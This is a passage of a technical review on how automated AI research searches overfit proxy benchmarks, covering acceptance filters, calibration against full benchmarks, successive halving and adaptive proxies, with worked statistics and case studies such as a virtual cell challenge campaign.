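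Parallel searches weaken the protection if each has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that result, eight agents with separate Ladders would need eight times as many examples, or would have twice the error with the same number. Sharing one record among the agents avoids this.

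The Ladder can't help with a proxy that contains the wrong tasks, because its guarantee applies to new examples drawn from the same source as the test set. In the earlier example with too many ciphers, it would correctly report a gain of about 4 points on the proxy's mix of tasks, while the full benchmark score fell by 1 point.

### Filters in use

Some recent searches still use the simplest rule and add a check at the end. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapted *autoresearch* to combining 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The loop scored each candidate on forecasts up to 2016. After three independent searches had finished, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each winner on it once. The agent could not have tested candidates on this data, because it wasn't in the workspace during the search. The table gives the errors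 relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Search | Experiments | Relative error up to 2016 | Relative error, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three winners beat the simple average during the search, but only two did afterwards, and their advantages shrank by more than half. Run 3 had the second-best search score and the worst result on new data. With only 36 quarters in the later period, none of the improvements is statistically significant. Leaving out 2020, the first year of the pandemic, doesn't change which runs beat the average. The economy may have changed after 2016 in ways that hurt Run 3, so its failure isn't necessarily due to overfitting. Shin warns that a language model's training data may include information about the later years, which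 a clean workspace can't prevent.

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) re-measure the current version each time they test a change. While they train a coding model by reinforcement learning, another AI model proposes changes to the coding model's tools and automatic feedback. They run the old and new versions with the same model on the same tasks, and compare the share of attempts that succeed and the share that are usable for training. The second share excludes tasks where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. They keep a change if it raises at least one share and lowers neither.

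The rule has no margin or significance test. If a change has no real effect and the two rates vary independently, it has about a 25% chance of passing. The second rate therefore makes the rule stricter than a plain comparison but doesn't replace a margin. The rule can also reject real progress. If the model makes eight attempts at each task and its chance of success rises from 70% to 90%, the share of tasks with mixed results falls from 94% to 57%, and the rule would reject the change.

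Even so, the final system solved an average of 44.9% of tasks across three software-engineering benchmarks, compared with 41.9% when the tools stayed fixed after the first half of training. This comparison shows that the later tool changes helped as a group, but not that each one was worth keeping.

The most demanding filter of the three comes from Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, whose AI agents search for molecules and materials. The agents maintain a set of scientific principles, and the filter decides when a surprising result may change them. It uses three tests:

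- Repeating the measurement with the same evaluator must give a similar result. The search may then use the result to choose new experiments.
- A different evaluator must agree. The agent may then propose a new principle.
- An independent evaluator must find a gain on held-out cases. The principle is accepted once it has enough such results and none that contradict it.

A single later contradiction removes the principle and everything built on it, so the incumbent, in this case the principle, can lose its place without a better candidate to replace it.

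Li and colleagues tested the filter with parts of it removed. With all three tests in place, 4.8% of revisions were false. That share rose to 34.5% without the held-out test, and to 45.8% when repeats with the same evaluator counted as independent evidence. The filter detected 92.4% of the real effects, missing some of the weaker ones. It tests principles rather than models, but a model that benefits from a quirk of the proxy would likewise score well on every repeat.

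### What a strict filter discards

Any filter that rejects lucky results also rejects some real improvements, mainly small ones. With 400 tasks, a pass rate near 40% and a correlation of 0.8 between paired results, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. A filter that passes 5% of candidates with no true gain then keeps only 16% of those with a true gain of 1 point. A candidate needs a true gain of nearly 4 points to have an 80% chance of being kept.

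In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small Qwen model in rounds on programs whose output it had predicted wrongly. A filter compared each new version with the previous one on 400 test programs and kept the new version if it had more wins than losses. Schröder writes that the filter "filtered nothing", since it accepted all 12 versions in his last series of experiments, even though three of the gains were not statistically significant.

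One of those three won on 25 programs and lost on 19. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 23% of the time, so a strict filter would have rejected the version. On a separate exam with 889 questions, the same version won on 99 and lost on 55. The exam's questions come from only 25 templates, which makes the gain less certain, but later versions also improved on a fresh exam. In an earlier series, though, two of the versions that the lenient filter accepted showed no reliable gain on the exam.

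Schröder's program also recorded a stricter threshold that it didn't enforce, which fell from 2.5% in round 1 to 0.83% and 0.42% in the next two. These values follow the formula 5%/(*g*(*g* + 1)) for round *g* and add up to at most 5% however many rounds there are, so the chance of even one false keep stays below 5%. This works for three rounds, but by the hundredth test a candidate would have to win by about 4.4 standard errors. In a long search, a few false keeps are usually acceptable, and it is better to limit the share of keeps that are false.

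How strict to be depends on the relative harm of the two possible errors. Li and colleagues show that if accepting a false improvement does harm *a* and missing a real one does harm *b*, the best rule is to accept a change only when the probability that its effect is real exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 90% if accepting a false improvement is nine times as harmful as missing a real one, and 50% if the two are equally harmful. A lenient filter with regular confirmation runs may therefore be better for a search that can easily undo a change.

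Changes with small gains can also be tested together. Five changes that each add 1 point would add 5 points if their effects were independent, and the filter that kept 16% of them individually would keep the combination 94% of the time. But as with Karpathy's 20 changes, it wouldn't be clear which changes helped. Testing changes together also helps find pairs that work only in combination, such as the data mix and learning-rate schedule in the *Index SLM Technical Report*.

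Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave the search greedy, which can also affect the ideas an agent proposes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes about 100 experiments under a rule that kept a change only if it beat the current best. The agent came to prefer small, safe changes, and the paper attributes most of this to the rule rather than to the agent. About 80% of the accuracy gain on one image benchmark came from a single early idea. The paper suggests reserving part of the budget for bold ideas and developing some of them on a separate branch before comparing them with the current best.

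Always building on the best result so far may do only modest harm on many problems. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple agent that worked this way came close to the best agent, which explored a tree of alternatives. The simple approach did relatively well on tasks with many possible improvements, while broader exploration did better where improvements were rare. An agent that started with the simple approach and explored more widely once progress stalled did better than all six.

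## Checking the proxy against the full benchmark and repairing it

A confirmation run tests only one candidate, so it can't show how well the proxy will predict full benchmark results for the next hundred. A proxy that worked early in a search can also stop working as the candidates change. Testing the proxy itself requires calibration pairs, each consisting of one candidate's proxy score and its full benchmark score. Each pair requires a full evaluation, so a search may be limited to a few dozen.

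### Which candidates to score on both

In an ordinary search, only candidates with high proxy scores reach the full benchmark. Comparing the proxy and full scores of these candidates can reveal false gains, but it misses real gains among the candidates that the filter discarded.

Suppose a filter keeps 5 of 100 candidates. The search scores those 5 on the full benchmark, along with 10 drawn at random from the 95 rejected ones, and finds that one of the 10 is a real improvement. The best estimate is that the filter discarded 9 or 10 improvements. This estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 38, but scoring only the 5 kept candidates would have given no estimate.

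The winner's curse also makes the proxy look worse than it is when the pairs come from winners. Scoring the winners again on fresh proxy tasks before forming the pairs removes this bias. Winners also have similar scores, which lowers the correlation (range restriction).

A better plan is to group the candidates by proxy score and draw a few at random from each group, at several stages of the search. Smith did something similar in the DNA study, scoring 256 programs saved at different points in the score range of each run. For programs written in a single attempt, the two scores mostly agreed up to a proxy score of about 0.87 and then diverged. The proxy would have looked reliable if Smith had checked only ordinary programs, and useless if Smith had checked only the champions.

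The first pairs of proxy and full-benchmark scores should come before the search starts. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), which describes the training of AI research agents, recommends checking a new proxy against the final evaluation on development tasks and redesigning it if the two agree poorly.

### Measures of agreement

No single measure detects every kind of failure.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
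|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether higher proxy scores go with higher full scores | Errors between similar candidates, if a few large differences dominate |
| Rank agreement, such as Kendall's correlation | How often the proxy puts two candidates in the right order | How much the wrong choices cost |
| Share of changes read in the right direction | Whether the proxy can judge an edit to the incumbent | The size of the errors |
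| Residual from a fitted line, tracked over time | Whether the proxy is getting worse during the search | Faults already present when the line was fitted |

For the last measure, the search fits a line to its early calibration pairs and calculates, for each later candidate,

residual = *F* − (*a* + *bP*)

where *P* and *F* are again the proxy and full scores, and *a* and *b* are the intercept and slope of the line. A run of negative residuals means that proxy scores are rising faster than the full scores justify.

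The Amazon campaign described by Shi and colleagues shows why it is useful to check residuals as well as correlation. A line fitted to rounds 0 to 2 predicts a leaderboard score of about 0.91 for the internal record of 0.93 in round 3. The actual score was 0.85, a residual of −6 points. The correlation over all five rounds is still 0.88, which would not suggest a problem on its own.

It is also useful to measure the share of the proxy gain that carries over to the audit metric. In *Beneath the Diff*, plain *autoresearch* loops ran for 300 iterations on four language-model tasks, and only 38% to 49% of their proxy gain carried over, compared with 74% to 81% for a search that picked its edits at random from a fixed collection. However, the random search gained only about half as much on the proxy, so its audited gains were 2% to 19% smaller than those of the plain loops. A high share shows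 that the proxy's gains are believable, but a search with a lower share can still find better candidates.

All these measures are imprecise when there are few pairs. The usual confidence interval for a correlation *r* from *n* pairs starts by converting it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For a correlation of 0.88 from 10 pairs, *z* is 1.38 with a standard error of 0.38. Converting the ends of the interval back gives 0.56 to 0.97. With 40 pairs, the interval would be 0.78 to 0.94. Both intervals assume independent candidates, so they are probably too narrow for a search in which each candidate descends from the last.

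Checking only the direction of each change is even less informative. A proxy that gets the direction right for 7 of 10 changes may be no better than chance, since random guessing would get at least 7 right about 17% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a proxy that is right 70% of the time from random guessing takes nearly 40 changes, and the full benchmark must be precise enough to show the true direction of each one.

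### A month of repairs in the Virtual Cell Challenge

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that rebuilt its proxy several times. The system, PRAXIST-RA, entered a contest to predict how unfamiliar human cell lines respond when researchers suppress each of 300 genes. The official grader gave each team at most two results a day. Over 34 days, the system ran 4,550 experiments on its own proxy and received 47 official results, about one for every 97 experiments.

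The official score is the average of six metrics. On each metric, 0 means doing no better than predicting the average response for every gene, and 1 means doing as well as repeating the real experiment. The system's score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, which put it 123rd of 1,458 teams. The estimated cost was $7,703.

Each version of the proxy applied the six metrics to public data from cell lines that the model had not trained on. The versions differed mainly in which cells they held out.

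| Version | Used from | Held-out cells | Correlation with official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadig | Day 0 | A liver cancer line and a leukaemia line | 0.24 |
| hESC | Day 2 | One embryonic stem cell line | 0.79 |
| hESC thinned | Day 17 | The same line, with fewer molecules counted per cell | 0.88 |
| Cancer set | Day 25 | Six cancer and normal lines | – |
| Fold-clean simulation | Day 28 | Nine lines, each held out in turn | 0.76 |

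The first version of the proxy used cell lines similar to the training data and genes with unusually strong effects. One entry scored 0.33 on it but only 0.10 officially.

The next problem was a metric stuck at zero. One of the six metrics measures the error in the predicted responses, but gives a score of 0 to any error above a fixed threshold. In one run, all 108 complete evaluations scored 0 on it, so the scores didn't show whether a change had made the error larger or smaller. This was a floor effect like that of small models on Terminal-Bench. The run produced a gain of 0.155 on the proxy but only 0.024 on the official score. The researcher supervising the system pointed out the zeros, and on Day 6 the system made the raw error a separate objective, which measured progress below the floor. The largest official gain of the campaign, 0.0448, came three days later.

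On Day 16, an entry's official score rose by 0.0115, but its proxy score fell by 0.010. The system traced the disagreement to measurement depth, which is how many RNA molecules are counted in each cell. The proxy's stem cells had about 54,000 each, while the challenge's cells had a median of 20,000, so the proxy's data was much less noisy. Because the official metrics adjust for noise, the same prediction could score differently at the two depths. The system randomly discarded counts from the stem cells until the depths matched. The proxy then ranked four earlier entries in the same order as their official scores.

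The thinned version had the highest correlation but was unreliable for small changes. In a later check against recent official results, it got the direction right for only 1 of 3 changes, while the cancer set was right on all 4. The cancer set soon failed too, showing a gain of 0.0192 for a change that lost 0.0033 officially. The thinned version's correlation is probably high largely because early and late entries differ so much, and those differences are little help in comparing two neighbouring late entries.

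Agreement among several local tests didn't guarantee a better official score either. On Day 28, the researcher suggested a published method called PIE. It passed on all four local cell lines, then lowered the official score by 0.0054. The paper lists a blend with an external model that lowered the official score by the same amount and had a local gain of only 0.0006. If this blend was the PIE entry, its local gain was small enough to be noise. Alternatively, the four local lines may have shared a fault that the official cells didn't have.

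Wang and colleagues classify the 47 official submissions by purpose. They expected 36 to be improvements, and 23 of these set a new best. Another 9 were meant to answer a specific question, with no gain expected, and 2 repeated an earlier entry. One of the 9 scored below the incumbent on Day 8 but was the first entry to score above 0 on the stuck metric, and its method for predicting the size of each response later contributed to the largest gain. A full evaluation can therefore be worthwhile even when the candidate is unlikely to set a new best.

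The campaign is good evidence that official results can expose specific faults in a proxy, but weaker evidence of how much the repairs improved it. It was a single campaign, which the researcher steered with 178 messages. Few calibration pairs were available, and most came from entries that had done well on the proxy. Correlations for the different versions were calculated on different sets of entries, and the four entries used to check the thinned version were already known when the system built it.

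The first version of the proxy got the direction of 2 of 6 changes right, and the last version got 7 of 10. If the two versions were equally reliable, an improvement at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The case for the depth repair is stronger because the official scoring formula explains why depth matters.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The steps below are for candidates on which the two benchmarks disagree. Checks that use fewer resources and are more general come first, but a score suspiciously close to perfect justifies going straight to the last step.

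1. Measure both gains again. Suppose the proxy shows a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2, and the full benchmark shows a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 3. The gap of 5 points has a standard error of 3.6, so it could easily be noise. If the proxy gain disappears on fresh tasks of the same kind, it was either luck or overfitting to the old tasks. If the gain and the gap both persist, the proxy differs from the full benchmark in some systematic way.

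2. Compare the scores by task type. If the changes within each type agree but the totals don't, the cause is the mix of tasks, and reweighting may fix it. If the two benchmarks disagree within one type, the tasks of that type probably differ, for example in difficulty. A type on which every candidate scores 0% or 100% can't guide the search at all.

3. Check the evaluation settings. Run the same model on a few identical tasks through both scoring systems, and compare the prompts, length limits, number of attempts and extracted answers. Different scores for the same answers point to the scoring program, and different answers point to the prompt or the other settings. The mismatch in measurement depth was a problem of this kind.

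4. Rerun the controls. The two-by-two control shows whether the gain that failed to carry over came from the data, the recipe or their interaction. The baseline needs checking too. In the virtual cell campaign, one apparent loss arose because the reference model had trained on a cell line that was supposed to be held out. With clean models, the loss became a gain, and the entry it supported raised the official score by 0.0061.

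5. Inspect the winning candidate. Stored answers, training on held-out data or code that exploits the scoring formula all point to a proxy that the search has learned to exploit. One virtual cell model had trained on the held-out answers and scored close to the maximum, and 11 later variants inherited the fault. Wang and colleagues discarded those runs and added automatic checks.

More than one check can find a fault, so it's worth checking that a repair removes all of the disagreement between the proxy and the full benchmark. The search should then rescore the incumbent and some rejected candidates on the repaired proxy, because the old scores are no longer comparable. Testing the repair requires new calibration pairs, since the repaired proxy will almost certainly fit the pairs that prompted the repair.

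### Successive halving

A search with many candidates and few full evaluations can increase the budget in stages. The best-known method is successive halving, which *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) traces to work published in 2013 and 2016. It works as follows:

1. Score all *N* candidates using a small budget, such as one hour of training or 25 tasks each.
2. Keep the best 1/*η* of them, where *η* is 2 or more, and discard the rest.
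3. Multiply the budget per candidate by *η*, and score the survivors again.
4. Repeat until the survivors have had the full budget.

Every round uses about the same total budget because the number of candidates shrinks as fast as the budget per candidate grows. In this invented example, eight recipes start with one hour of training each, and *η* is 2. The last column shows what each recipe would score after eight hours, although the search measures this score only for B.

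| Recipe | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 50 | 52 |
| B | 38 | 45 | 51 | 54 |
| C | 37 | 42 | – | 47 |
| D | 36 | 43 | – | 49 |
| E | 34 | – | – | 58 |
| F | 33 | – | – | 45 |
| G | 31 | – | – | 44 |
| H | 28 | – | – | 41 |

If training can resume where it stopped, the search takes 20 hours instead of the 64 needed to train every recipe in full. It picks B, the second-best recipe. The best one, E, learns slowly at first, so the search discards it after one hour.

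Successive halving depends on the early rankings resembling the final ones. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this in *LCDB 1.1*. They measured how the error of classical machine-learning methods changes with the amount of training data, then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. It almost always picked the best method or the runner-up in the group whose learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently.

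About 14% of the curves had an irregular shape, such as an error that rose with more data. But two regular curves can also cross, as those of A and B do in the example. The experiments used standard classifiers on tabular data, so the percentages may not apply to language models. Curves do cross in language model training, though, as when one optimiser overtakes another late in training.

A larger starting budget makes early mistakes less likely but leaves room for fewer candidates. Hyperband, summarised in *Parameter Optimization with Conscious Allocation (POCA)* (2023), addresses this trade-off by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) uses a simpler design as a baseline, training every candidate for one pass through the data and then training only the top few in full. This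 design has fewer stages at which a good candidate can be discarded by mistake, but the ranking after that single pass decides which candidates are trained in full.

Another safeguard is to finish training a randomly chosen rejected recipe. In the example, finishing one of the four recipes discarded after the first hour would take another 7 hours, with a one in four chance of picking E. Picking any other recipe would still give the search a calibration pair from below the cutoff, which successive halving otherwise never provides.

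### Proxies that change during the search

Successive halving raises the budget for the candidates that survive. Another approach is to improve the proxy for all candidates as the search narrows. Baskaran and colleagues describe a system that adds this to MLEvolve, a program that explores a graph of possible machine-learning solutions. A separate layer evaluates every candidate under the same conditions and gradually brings the evaluation closer to full training. A rough score may be enough early in the search, when candidates tend to differ a lot, but a better one is needed later because the differences are smaller.

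The published result is a single run on one MLE-bench task, predicting the pressure in a medical ventilator. Within 12 hours, the run reached a mean absolute error of 0.1354, lower than any earlier method's. This shows that an adaptive proxy can be part of a strong system, but we can't tell from a single run how much the proxy contributed. Any system with an adaptive proxy also has to re-score its current best candidate whenever it changes the evaluation, because scores from different evaluations aren't comparable.

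Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ArchPilot*, combine several proxies and use calibration pairs to decide how much each should count. Their system trains each candidate for one pass through 10% of the data. It then measures the error on ordinary validation data, on data with added noise, and on data with some of the inputs removed. The candidate's score is a weighted average of the three. Once at least five candidates have also had full training, the system chooses the weights *λ* that minimise

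‖*Zλ* − *Y*‖² + *α*‖*λ*‖²

Here *Z* contains the candidates' proxy scores and *Y* their results after full training. The second term discourages extreme weights, and a final adjustment forces them to be non-negative and sum to 1. If the weights change enough, the system re-scores every candidate and restarts the search from the best ones. It stops using proxies when less than two hours remain.

With 2.5 GPU-hours for each of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, ArchPilot ranked behind 61% of the human entries on average, compared with 65% for the next-best agent. It won medals on 14 tasks and the other agent on 13, so the advantage was small. Because the comparison is between whole systems, the effect of the reweighting is unclear. Five pairs are very few for choosing three weights, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be unreliable when data is noisy or sparse. Restarting can also discard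 promising candidates that the search had barely explored.

Janus, a system from Liu and colleagues, has a language model write new proxy programs during the search. Janus fits these proxies to the real results so far and favours those that rank the best candidates correctly. A candidate can replace the incumbent only after a real evaluation. Some candidates skip the proxies and go straight to real evaluation, so the search may find good candidates that every proxy scores too low.

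On five engineering problems, Janus reached 99% of the final improvement of a search without proxies while using an average of 59% fewer real evaluations (range 17% to 83%). Janus selects its proxies mainly by how well they rank the top few candidates. When Liu and colleagues selected them by overall rank correlation instead, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.8% on a network problem and from 656% to 405% on an optical one. With only three runs of each version, the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but their direction makes sense because a search rarely benefits from ranking its worst candidates correctly.

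Another option is to shorten each full evaluation. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a pair of classifiers to predict from an AI agent's actions so far whether it will complete its task, and stops the run once either is confident enough. On three agent benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of the steps and kept the ranking of agents almost unchanged, with rank correlations of at least 0.959. But it shifted each agent's score by one to two points on average, which may be more than the effect of a typical edit. The classifiers are also fitted to earlier agents, so a search that relies on their predictions uses another proxy.

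### When the full benchmark becomes a proxy too

Repairing a proxy means using full benchmark scores to make decisions. If you do this often enough, the search also starts to select for luck and quirks in the full benchmark. By the end of the virtual cell campaign, the researchers had been making decisions based on the official validation score for 34 days. The last four new best scores added only 0.0021 in total, and each gain was about the size of the noise from the model's random seed.

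*Beneath the Diff* addresses this with three metrics. The search optimises the first. Every 10 iterations, a separate program compares the gain on that metric with the gain on an audit metric, and undoes recent changes if the gap is too large. The agent never sees the audit score, only a notice that its changes were undone. Nothing in the search uses the third, blind metric, and each run is scored on it once at the end.

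Adding only this check to a plain loop raised the share of the gain that carried over to the blind metric from 41% to 62% and reduced the gain on the first metric by about 5%. The share that carried over was lower on the blind metric than on the audit metric, by 5 percentage points for the three methods that used the audit metric and by 3 to 4 points for the four that didn't. This suggests that using the audit metric probably caused little overfitting. The program checked it only about 30 times per run and, like the Ladder, revealed very little each time.

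The Virtual Cell Challenge's final test scored each team's last entry once on three new cell lines. PRAXIST-RA's entry scored 0.2199, down from 0.2342 on validation, and placed 102nd of 807 teams. The new cell lines were also less similar to the public data, so the drop alone doesn't prove overfitting. Among the 141 teams that had scored at least 0.2 on validation, the median drop was 0.012, close to PRAXIST-RA's 0.014. This suggests that its search did not overfit much more than its rivals did, but they may all have overfit, since they had all received feedback on the same validation lines.

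The search must never have access to a set reserved for one final score. The team should choose the candidate and the method of analysis before seeing the result. Scoring the original baseline at the same time allows a paired comparison. If the team uses a disappointing result to choose a different candidate, the set has become another validation set, and the team will need fresh tasks to get an unbiased estimate for the new candidate.
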